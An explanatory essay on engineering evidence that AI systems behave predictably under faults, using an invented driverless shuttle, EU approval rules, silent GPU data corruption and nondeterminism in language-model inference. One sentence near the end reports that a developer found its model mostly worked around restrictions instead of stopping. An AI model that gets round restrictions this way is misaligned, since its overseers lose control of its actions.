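# Evidence that an AI system behaves predictably under faults: accuracy levels, confidence thresholds and design records

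## What the evidence is meant to show, and a worked example

Developers of AI systems that can hurt people are accountable for what those systems do when something goes wrong, such as when mud covers a camera lens or a remote service that the system relies on stops responding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Mud on the lens is a fault, and it has caused a failure if the software then stops detecting pedestrians.

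Most systems work less well with a part missing. A developer can try to show how much worse the system gets, and that it then does what its designers intended, soon enough to matter. The rules for this kind of evidence are most exact for road vehicles and aircraft, but the same questions come up for language models and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools).

### A driverless shuttle

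Take an invented case. A driverless shuttle carries people around a fixed loop in a business park, in daylight, at 20 km/h. Two cameras film the road ahead. A trained model turns their images into a pedestrian score between 0 and 1, a number that serves as a sign of how likely it is that a person is in the way, and the shuttle brakes when the score reaches 0.05. That is a low bar, on the reasoning that a needless stop costs far less than a missed person. The developer has written down how often the shuttle may miss someone:

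| Condition | Speed | Pedestrians missed, at most | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 20 km/h | 1% | 95% |
| One camera blocked | 10 km/h | 3% | 95% |

If something blocks a camera, the shuttle must also start to slow down within 0.5 seconds. At 20 km/h it covers about 2.8 metres in that time. At 10 km/h its braking distance is roughly a quarter of that at 20 km/h, which gives the developer some grounds for accepting a higher miss rate at the lower speed, though someone still has to defend that judgement. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and failing to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred would be unacceptable in a real shuttle.

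### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system through verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements. *System Verification*, an article by Snoderly and Faisandier in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK, an online reference work), describes it as confirmation by objective evidence. Validation checks that a system that meets its requirements also does what its users and surroundings need. One definition in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* explains this as "The right system was built" and refers to the "intended operational environment."

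Suppose the shuttle's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. The developer tests it on thousands of people standing and walking, finds that it misses fewer than 1% of them, and completes verification. Then a clinic opens on the shuttle's loop. Some of its patients use wheelchairs, and occasionally one falls in the road. The shuttle could hit such a person and still meet every requirement. More verification would not have found the problem, because testers check the shuttle against the same requirements that leave these people out.

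Real requirements have gaps like this, some of them deliberate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper restricts the requirement on body posture to upright poses and states that SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. This is a sensible way to limit the work for a demonstrator, but validation would need to address the restriction if the system were used on a public road.

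Fault handling also needs both verification and validation. To verify the blocked-camera requirement, the developer covers a lens, times the reaction and counts the misses. To validate it, someone has to ask whether a shuttle running at 10 km/h on one camera is acceptable on that road, and whether a single blocked lens is the right fault to worry about, since low sun could blind both cameras at once.

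### Why a trained model upsets the usual method

Snoderly and Faisandier note that verification generally has a binary result, in which the obtained result either matches the expected one or doesn't. This works well for a conventional brake controller because the specification states what the output must be for any pedal position, and an engineer can go through the specification line by line.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People can write down some rules for the category, but not a complete set, so they have to rely on examples for the rest. That is a large part of why developers train a model to recognize pedestrians instead of programming one. The lack of a complete specification also conflicts with ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which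 assumes one at every stage of refinement.

Salay and Czarnecki argue, I think rightly, that training data are not a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases in it, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so they are the most likely to be underrepresented.

They also calculated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, the share is about half for both verification and testing. With a specification but a model whose inner workings nobody can read, it is 0.97 for testing and about a quarter for other forms of verification, such as code inspection. These shares don't translate directly into a loss of safety, but they explain why so much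 of the evidence for trained models comes from testing.

Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* reports a survey in which engineers ranked two difficulties near the top. One is the lack of an "oracle", a source of the right answer for each input. The other is that no AI system can be 100% accurate. The first difficulty is milder than it sounds for pedestrian detection, because almost anyone can look at a photograph and tell whether there is a person in it. But nobody can supply a rule that would settle every photograph in advance.

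So developers test the model on labelled examples that played no part in training and count its errors. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe the goal as auditable evidence that a model will keep meeting its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. SMIRK's documents set an absolute requirement for the whole system and statistical ones for its detector. The system must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For pedestrians on or near the road whom the car would reach in under four seconds, the detector must achieve 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The detector still either passes or fails, but a single missed pedestrian is no longer enough to make it fail.

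A proportion also raises the question "of what?", and here the mathematics helps. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its errors are systematic. Chance comes in only through the inputs the world happens to supply:

Probability of a wrong output = Σ Pr(x) · 1(x)

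The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Pr(x) is how often x turns up, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Because Pr(x) depends on where the model is used, the same model can have different miss rates in a business park and outside a school.

This is why an accuracy figure needs an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, weather and times of day. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and no dirt on the sensors. That last condition rules out the fault that the shuttle has to survive. A blocked lens changes the model's inputs but not the model itself, so a miss rate measured through clean lenses can't be used as the miss rate with a lens covered. The shuttle needs its second figure and a second set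 of tests to support it.

### The component and the system around it

Pullum advises treating the AI part as one subsystem among others and checking its interfaces too. The definitions of verification and validation do not change. The European Commission likewise defines an automated driving system as hardware and software together. It kept that definition, and those of fault, failure and operational design domain, when it amended the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). In a draft specification on verification and validation, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) describe an AI system as typically made up of AI and non-AI components. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025, and a second version, ISO/IEC (2026), reached the approval stage in February 2026.

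Pai separates the model (the mathematical function), the component (the model, the hardware it runs on, and the processing before and after it) and the whole system. The distinction matters because a component can be far more reliable than its model. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The component looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the model has detected it in at least 6. The safety target allows the component to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. From that target, Pai derives a requirement that the model miss the sign in at most one image in ten. At that rate, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve is about 1 in 20,000, well within the target.

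The derivation assumes, however, that the camera works normally and that misses in different images are independent. Suppose dirt on the lens raises the miss rate per image from 0.1 to 0.3. The same formula then gives nearly 4 missed signs in 100, about 770 times as many as before. The true rate is probably higher still, because a smear that hides the sign in one image is likely to hide it in the next eleven.

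Faults elsewhere in the system can make the model's accuracy irrelevant. In SMIRK, the software passes a camera image to the pedestrian detector only when the radar has picked up an object on a collision course. If the radar fails, the detector never receives the image, however accurate it is. Borg and colleagues' safety case covers the recognition component, which does not include the radar or brakes.

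For the shuttle, the 1% and the 3% are percentages of pedestrians, not images. The half-second reaction and the drop to 10 km/h depend on whatever detects the blockage, the speed controller and the brakes, so testing the model alone cannot support either figure.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Engineers, statisticians and safety assessors use the word "confidence" to mean different things, and a document about an AI system can easily contain all of these meanings.

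The first is the model score, the number a model attaches to a single output. Borg and colleagues use "confidence" this way when they describe SMIRK as braking if "the confidence is above a threshold". The shuttle's 0.05 is a threshold on such a score. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of a pedestrian only if the model's scores match real frequencies.

Statistical confidence is a property of a test procedure. At 95% confidence, if the developer repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples, at least 95% of the repetitions would give a correct bound. A shuttle that actually misses more than 3% of pedestrians would therefore pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Pai notes that some authors instead use "confidence" for the probability that an error estimate falls outside its tolerance, and "accuracy" for the tolerance itself. Pai renames both to avoid confusion with their meanings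 in aircraft certification.

The remaining meaning of confidence is an assessor's belief in the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather itself. This is easy to confuse with statistical confidence, but the 95% of a test follows mathematically from certain assumptions, for instance that the test pedestrians resemble the real ones, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept those assumptions. If the developer filmed every test in July, the result can still have 95% statistical confidence, but a sensible assessor would have little confidence that it holds in November.

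Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a related distinction. Confidence in a claim that contains a numeric estimate reflects uncertainty about that number, while confidence in an absolute claim is a separate, subjective probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to a fragment of a safety case with seven parts and found that 95% belief in the overall claim required 99.3% belief in every part. They caution that this holds for an argument in which all the parts must be true and are independent of one another. No instrument can measure 99.3% belief, and other authors avoid such figures. Diemert and Weber's *Certus* (2025) lets assessors express their judgement in graded words. A method described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) counts how many of the listed doubts have been resolved, but resolving twelve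 out of fifteen does not mean there is an 80% chance that the claim is true.

### The form of the claim

An older definition of reliability already has several of the necessary parts. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification and validation for machine learning in cars, gives it as the probability that a component performs its required functions for a desired period, without failure, in specified environments, "with a desired confidence". That definition is about how long things go right. A claim about faults has to start from the moment something has gone wrong, and its full form is:

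> Under fault F, the system does B within time T, with accuracy A, shown at statistical confidence C.

The claim for the shuttle is that, on its loop in daylight with one of its two cameras blocked, it begins slowing to 10 km/h within 0.5 seconds, and at that speed it misses at most 3% of pedestrians, shown at 95% statistical confidence. The 95% applies to the miss rate, and the half-second is a separate limit. The claim leaves out the model score because the score threshold of 0.05 is a means of reaching the 3%. It also leaves out the assessor's belief, which is a judgement about whether the claim is true.

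Each letter rules out one way the claim could be empty. "The shuttle remains safe if a camera fails" gives a tester no behaviour to look for and no rate that a test could contradict. Leaving out T is a less obvious mistake. Before the shuttle has slowed down, neither of its two miss rates applies, because it has only one working camera but is still travelling at up to 20 km/h.

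## What counts as a fault

A claim about how a system behaves under a fault is only as exact as its description of that fault. "A camera fails" could mean that its picture goes black, freezes or arrives half a second late. A shuttle that slows down when the picture goes black may continue at full speed when the picture freezes.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a third term, error, between fault and failure. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. When mud lands on the shuttle's left lens, the image in memory has a brown patch where a person is standing, and the pedestrian score comes out too low. Both are errors, and they lead to a failure only if the shuttle then doesn't brake.

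The word "adjudged" fits because someone has to decide how far back to look for the cause. One investigator might blame the mud, while another might blame the designer who left out a lens washer.

The chain from fault to failure often stops early. The mud may cover only a patch of sky, or the other camera may see the person clearly enough to push the score over 0.05. Avizienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system, either because it has redundancy or because it overwrites the bad data before using it. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error. Dormant faults are a particular worry in code that handles faults. The code that takes over when a camera drops out hardly ever runs, so a bug in it can go unnoticed for years and then cause an error just when the shuttle has lost a camera.

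Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a repeating chain in which the failure of one part causes a fault in the next. When a camera stops delivering usable images, the camera has failed, but for the software that reads those images, this is a fault in the input. A document therefore has to specify which component it is about, because that determines whether "fault" or "failure" is the right word.

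The European Commission's regulation defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour. Read literally, this leaves out a shuttle that brakes hard on an empty road. The regulation covers that case with a wider term, "malfunctioning behaviour", which includes both failures and unintended behaviour, judged against the design intent. It has no term for the middle stage, which is a bigger problem for testers. To find out whether a monitor (a part that watches the AI component or its inputs and reports faults) reacted in time, they have to look at what happened between the mud and the missed braking.

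### When nothing is broken

A system can also be dangerous even when every part works. The European Commission therefore separates functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, from operational safety, which concerns hazards "without system faults". Operational safety covers missed and false detections, disturbances such as fog, rain and low sun, and foreseeable misuse or mistakes by passengers and other road users. The Commission's 2026 amendment did not change either definition.

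Suppose the shuttle's lenses are clean, its processor is computing correctly, and the model gives a score of 0.03 to a man in a grey coat in front of a grey wall. The shuttle doesn't brake. This is a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system produces a wrong output although nothing in it is broken.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI in cars. It adapts ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that fits trained models poorly, to cover malfunctioning behaviour. It also extends ISO 21448, a standard for functions that rely on sensors and algorithms to understand the vehicle's surroundings, to cover functional insufficiencies. The document proposes a causal model of these insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements. ISO's abstract lists three sources of risk: output insufficiencies,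 systematic errors and random hardware errors.

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a component that recognises traffic signs. It concentrates on errors caused by functional insufficiencies, which is reasonable for an example, but a developer who copied it would still have no evidence about how the component behaves when the camera is broken.

Faults and insufficiencies need different evidence. A tester can cover a camera lens and compare the system's behaviour with the lens covered and uncovered. This isn't possible with an insufficiency, because there is no version of the same model without it, so the tester has to search for inputs that the model gets wrong. The shuttle's claim involves both. The blocked camera is a fault, but once the shuttle has slowed to 10 km/h, many of the pedestrians it misses will be missed because of an insufficiency,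 where a clean camera filmed them but an intact model scored them too low.

### Kinds of fault

How long a fault lasts and whether anything reports it both matter for planning tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective processors at ByteDance, describes three ways a computation can go wrong: the program may crash, the hardware or software may detect an error and stop the program, or the program may carry on with wrong data. Only the third is silent, meaning that nothing reports it.

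| Kind of fault | Example | Transient or lasting | Announced or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Radiation flips a bit in a stored model weight | The radiation is brief, but the wrong weight stays until something reloads it | Silent if error correction misses it |
| Processor | A worn circuit sometimes multiplies wrongly | Lasting, with occasional effects | Usually silent |
| Sensor | Mud covers a lens | Lasting until someone cleans it | Silent unless a monitor checks the image |
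| Software and versions | An update replaces the model but keeps the old score threshold | Lasting until someone corrects it | Silent |
| Late or missing data | An image reaches the model 0.3 seconds late | Either | A missing image is easy to report, a late one less so |
| Tools and services | A timetable service sends an agent yesterday's timetable | Often transient | Silent, whereas an error message would announce it |
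| Surroundings | A traffic light goes dark | Lasting until repair | In plain view, but no signal reaches the vehicle |

The version fault in the table is what Avizienis and colleagues call a configuration fault, a wrong setting that often arrives with a software update. The threshold of 0.05 was right for the old model. If the new model gives generally lower scores, the shuttle will detect fewer people, even though the model and the threshold each passed their own tests.

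Late data deserve more attention than they get. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels about 1.7 metres in 0.3 seconds, so even a perfectly accurate detection that arrives that late refers to a position the shuttle has already left. Health checks tend to focus more on whether a machine computes correctly than on how fast. *GUARD*, a paper on large training clusters, describes "fail-slow" machines that pass such checks but delay all the others.

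An agent has the same problem with its tools. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) refers to earlier experiments in which researchers made tools unavailable, corrupted the responses of online services or had tools return wrong results. The agent can react to an unavailable tool, but a wrong result in the right format looks like any other answer, and the agent may base its later steps on it.

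A lasting fault can look transient if it only occasionally causes errors. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training job 50 times on a processor they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Anyone who saw only that run would have taken the fault to be transient. In another case, a reboot seemed to fix a processor, which then passed every diagnostic test, but the corruption returned a month later because the defect had been there throughout, dormant most of the time.

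### How often processors go wrong silently

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a symptom of hardware faults in which a processor produces incorrect results "without any hardware indication". In the terms used above, the corruption is an error and the fault is in the circuits. The best field data come from training large language models, because developers run thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks and have a strong financial reason to find the faulty ones.

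Lei and colleagues built a detection system for ByteDance's training jobs. It runs checks that take little compute during training, and when a result looks suspicious, it repeats the computation or compares two runs of it. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose fault affected a part of the computation that the system didn't cover.

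That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which a job on 10,000 GPUs would reach in about eight days. Other companies' figures are of the same order of magnitude. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported such events every week or two when training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about keeping stored data intact through crashes, reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If the 1.4% applies to all 419, silent corruption interrupted training about six times, or once every nine days. This count excludes corruption that never interrupted training, so the true number of incidents was probably higher.

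The same paper also quotes a Meta analysis in which about 1 in 1,000 machines was affected. The other figures are for events rather than machines, so they don't conflict with this one. Counting bad machines is also more useful, because the events are not spread evenly. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices, and as ByteDance removed those devices, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

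Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company to see why ordinary tests miss them. Only a quarter of the defects were found before the GPUs went into service, and about 40% appeared around a year later, which suggests wear. When the researchers replayed the exact computation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Twenty-three is a small sample, but the late defects weaken evidence that consists only of tests before delivery.

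If an operator ran 1,000 shuttles for ten hours a day, each with one comparable processor, the fleet would have roughly two incidents a year at the ByteDance rate. This estimate is crude, since vehicles use different chips and run a finished model instead of training one, and most wrong results would do no harm. But the dangerous case, which is not visible in the average, is a single shuttle with a defective chip that keeps making the same mistake on the same stretch of road.

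### Hard cases

Fog is the easiest of the disputed cases to classify, because the European Commission lists it by name among the disturbances that occur without system faults. Fog may block the shuttle's sensors as completely as mud would, but the shuttle is intact. The developer has to show either that the shuttle copes with fog, or that fog is excluded from the operational design domain and the shuttle stops when fog appears.

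Dirt on the lens affects the software's input much as fog does, but it travels with the shuttle and stays after the weather clears, until someone removes it. It therefore makes sense to call it an abnormal condition of the camera. This distinction between faults and weather is still a convention. Avizienis and colleagues allow for external faults, which start outside a system and enter through its hardware or inputs, and on that broader view fog could be a fault too. A developer can choose either convention as long as either the team that tests faults or the team that tests weather covers fog.

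A traffic light that goes dark is a failure of the road authority's equipment. The regulation lists infrastructure alongside fog, so for a shuttle that only looks at the light, this is a disturbance rather than a fault. If the light also sends a radio message saying when it will turn green, and the shuttle relies on that message, then the light is a supporting service and the loss of the message is a fault in the shuttle's inputs. For automated parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment holds the manufacturer responsible for the availability and security of any outside information that the system relies on.

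A learned bias is harder to classify. Suppose the model misses wheelchair users five times as often as people on foot because few wheelchair users appeared in its training data. No part has broken, the weights haven't changed since training, and the case fits the regulation's example of a missed detection well, so it is a functional insufficiency. Avizienis and colleagues would trace it to a fault in development, perhaps an omission in the specification, which better explains who made the mistake. But "functional insufficiency" is the more useful label for testing, because the bias was present in every test the developer ran. It doesn't begin at a particular moment, so there is no starting point from which to measure "within time T".

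Suppose someone designs a printed pattern that makes the model overlook whoever wears it. Avizienis and colleagues treat an attack as an external fault that succeeds only if the system also has an internal fault, a vulnerability. Here the vulnerability is the model's insufficiency, and the attacker supplies the input that exposes it. Pai's formula for the miss rate weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can present even the rarest input every day. A shuttle that misses 1% of ordinary pedestrians might miss everyone wearing the pattern, so a developer can't use the 1% as evidence about attacks.

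### What a fault model states

Developers record these decisions in a fault model, the stated set of faults that a test or proof covers. It specifies each fault's type, location, timing and duration, and how many faults occur at once. For example, in each faulty run of their experiments on agents, Rubey and colleagues flip two bits in one randomly chosen model weight. They flip two because the error correction in modern GPUs repairs a single flipped bit. The damage lasts for the whole run. The agent's tools and surroundings stay free of faults, so the experiments don't test what happens when a tool fails.

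For the shuttle's blocked camera, the fault model could read:

| Item | What the shuttle's fault model states |
|---|---|
| Kind | An opaque layer hides a camera's whole view, and the camera goes on sending images |
| Place | The outside of the left or right lens, with separate tests for each |
| Time | Anywhere on the loop, at any speed up to 20 km/h, with or without a pedestrian in view; the layer arrives within 0.1 seconds |
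| Number | One camera, with everything else working |
| Duration | Until a member of staff cleans the lens |

Each line changes what the developer has to show. "With or without a pedestrian in view" means the developer must cover the lens just as someone steps into the road in some tests. The duration determines how long passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the higher miss rate. If staff clean the lenses only at night, a shuttle splashed at nine in the morning could run all day under the 3% limit instead of the 1% limit.

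The fault model in the table leaves out a half-covered lens, which may be the harder problem because the image still looks plausible. It also leaves out a frozen image and dirt that builds up over a week, which gives no clear moment from which to count half a second. The "one camera" line is the most doubtful, because a puddle that splashes one lens can easily splash the other.

### Gaps in the list

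Any such list is incomplete, which is a serious objection to the whole approach. Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether they are natural or human-made and whether they are malicious. This gives 256 combinations in theory. They consider 31 of these likely and add that people may identify more. They also warn that people choosing which faults to guard against can leave some out.

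Studies of silent corruption show that a fault model that relies on error correction can leave out a fault that happens in practice. Rubey and colleagues left out single flipped bits, reasoning that error correction repairs them. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe memory as protected by error correction, and say it was not the source of the corruption they saw. But Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a stored number had changed by exactly one bit between being written and being read, and the error correction had not reacted.

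A stated list of faults helps reviewers notice omissions that somebody is able to think of. For example, a reviewer who reads "one camera, with everything else working" can ask about a puddle. The list is less helpful for faults that nobody has imagined, and a long, official-looking one may even discourage people from trying to imagine them.

Developers can cover more faults by describing them by their effects. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a camera, but its output can be wrong only in content, timing or both, following the division of failures by Avizienis and colleagues. A test with a frozen image covers a crashed driver, a jammed buffer and causes no one has thought of, provided that they all freeze the image in the same way. This works well for late, missing or frozen images, but wrong content is a very large category, and developers still have to choose which wrong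 images to test.

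## What counts as predictable behaviour under a fault

A fault model sets out what may go wrong, and the developer still has to decide what the system should do about it. The usual answer is that it should behave predictably, but people use that word for at least four different claims. For the shuttle with one camera blocked, they look like this:

| Claim | What it means for the shuttle |
|---|---|
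| Repeatable output: the same input always gives the same output | The same two images always give the same target speed |
| Bounded output: outputs stay inside a stated range | The target speed stays between 0 and 10 km/h |
| Specified response: a named fault leads to a named response within a stated time | The shuttle begins slowing to 10 km/h within 0.5 seconds |
| Bounded rate: bad outcomes stay below a stated frequency | At 10 km/h, the shuttle misses at most 3% of pedestrians |

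A claim in the table doesn't necessarily imply the next one, as some thought experiments show.

Suppose a trained network sets the target speed directly from camera images. It outputs 8 km/h every time it receives one particular muddy image, but 19 km/h every time if a single pixel is different. The output is perfectly repeatable and still leaves the stated range. Since a moving camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, strict repeatability guarantees very little about how the system behaves on the road.

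Suppose a random number generator replaced the network and picked a new target speed every second, while a limiter, a few lines of ordinary code, capped that speed at 10 km/h whenever a camera was out of action. An engineer could confirm that the cap always holds by reading the limiter's code. But nobody could predict what the shuttle would do within that limit when a camera was blocked. It might crawl, stop, or set off again just as someone stepped in front of it.

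Suppose instead that the developer gives up on 10 km/h and makes the shuttle stop within two seconds whenever mud blocks a camera, wherever the shuttle is. If a railway siding crosses the business park and the shuttle spends 1% of its running time on the crossing, about one blockage in a hundred will leave it standing on the track. The shuttle responds exactly as specified every time, but how often this leads to a collision depends on the trains.

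A limit on the error rate also doesn't establish how the system will respond to a particular fault. A developer who has shown only that the shuttle misses at most 3% of pedestrians can't tell an investigator what it will do the next time mud lands on a lens.

The full form of the shuttle's claim requires a specified response (behaviour B within time T) and a bounded rate (accuracy A at statistical confidence C). It doesn't require the other two properties, an enforced range and repeatable output, but they help engineers meet it. Simple code can enforce a range even around a model that nobody can interpret, and repeatable output lets engineers replay a failure until they understand it.

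### Why a language model's answers vary

Language models often lack repeatable output, although it sounds like the easiest of the four to get from a computer. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most services then choose one at random, favouring tokens with high scores. An operator can turn this sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the service always takes the token with the highest score, but the same question can still get different answers.

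The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Every score in a language model comes from sums of thousands of numbers, and a GPU may split up those sums in different ways.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to batching in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes requests from many users together in batches. The batch size depends on traffic and affects how the GPU splits the sums, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a score. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits decide between them. Because each token depends on the ones before it,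 the answers can diverge from that point on.

Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

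Both birthplaces are correct, so an answer that changes between runs is not necessarily worse. But the variation can also affect measured accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that, again with sampling turned off, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size.

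This matters because a fault often moves work to other machines. When one server fails, the others take over its traffic and process larger batches, or the requests go to an older type of GPU kept in reserve. The answers may change even though every remaining machine is working correctly. Pai's premise that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input is true of the mathematical function, but not always of the service that runs it. A developer who has measured accuracy on the main machines therefore has to measure it on the reserve ones too.

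If a tester flips a bit in memory and the AI system's answer changes, the flipped bit may not be the cause, because the answer can also change when nothing is wrong. The tester first needs to know how often that happens.

### Stopping, slowing down and carrying on

Engineers distinguish three kinds of specified response to a fault. A fail-safe system enters a state in which it can do little harm, usually by switching off or stopping. A fail-operational system continues to do its whole task. In graceful degradation, the system does only part of its task, or does all of it less well, in a way its designers planned.

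The shuttle's drop to 10 km/h is graceful degradation. The developer could make the shuttle fail-operational by adding a third camera, so that it keeps to 20 km/h and a 1% miss rate after losing one. A fail-operational guarantee applies only to specified faults, and this one would cover only the first blocked camera, because no spare would remain after that. A sensible design might therefore keep full speed after one blocked camera, slow to 10 km/h after two, and stop after three.

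The last of these steps is difficult because the shuttle has to stop without being able to sense the path ahead. Slowing down earlier helps, since firm braking from 10 km/h can stop it in about a metre.

The term "fail-safe" is slightly misleading because it assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. A lift that stops between floors is inconvenient, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. Whether a road vehicle can stop safely depends on where it is, since stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. Aircraft therefore need far more fail-operational equipment than a slow shuttle does.

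The same choices come up for software that doesn't control a moving machine. Suppose a language model uses a search service to answer medical questions, and the service stops responding. The model can decline to answer, answer from its training with a warning, or switch to a second search service. Answering with a warning is probably the weakest option, because a reader in a hurry may skip the warning.

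An agent that stops when a fault occurs can leave a job half done. If it has paid 400 of 1,000 invoices when the accounting service fails, it has to leave a record of which ones it paid, or the next run will pay some of them twice. A developer also can't assume that an agent will stop when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that in most of the cases it examined, its model Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

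### What the EU requires of a driverless vehicle

The European Commission has written a specified response into law. Annex II of its 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle to diagnose its own faults and failures and then to judge whether it can still do the entire driving task. What comes next depends on the answer:

- If the fault does not significantly compromise performance, the vehicle must respond safely, and it may carry on.
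- If a failure prevents it from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.
- If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must take account of what still works.

The vehicle must also signal a major failure to the people on board, any remote operator and other road users immediately after detecting it.

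The shuttle doesn't fit clearly into either of the first two cases. Its miss rate triples, which looks like a significant loss of performance, but it can still drive. The Commission's definition of a "control strategy" is relevant because it lists a temporary cut in maximum speed among the possible responses to a failure. The developer would have to argue that the shuttle is still safe enough at 10 km/h to count as able to do its task. If an approval authority disagreed, the shuttle would have to stop.

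During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², although it may brake harder if the failure is severe. At that rate the shuttle stops from 20 km/h in about 1.4 seconds and 3.9 metres. Even braking at this rate may be rough on its passengers. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the Commission sets a general limit of 2.4 m/s² where no specific traffic rule applies, but vehicles may exceed it in an emergency. At 2.4 m/s² the same stop takes about 2.3 seconds and 6.4 metres.

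The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and road. For example, a shuttle must not stop on a railway crossing if it could have rolled clear. A stopped vehicle may leave only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone, so a shuttle stopped by a muddy lens stays where it is until someone cleans the lens. The one exception is that an operator, on board or remote, may request a move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever still works.

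These rules set no time limit between a fault and the start of the response. The 4.0 m/s² figure limits how hard the vehicle brakes, and "immediately" applies to the warning, counted from detection. A vehicle that took a minute to detect a blocked camera would break no stated time limit, though it would be hard to defend as safe. The developer has to set the half-second limit and justify it.

When the European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, it added fault tests for automated parking but did not change Annex II. In one test, testers cover a sensor that monitors the vehicle's path, and in another they cut a sensor's data connection. The vehicle must react "safely" or "appropriately", and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. Authorities can therefore use good judgement, but two authorities could also pass different behaviour.

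### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had specified how its cars should respond. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

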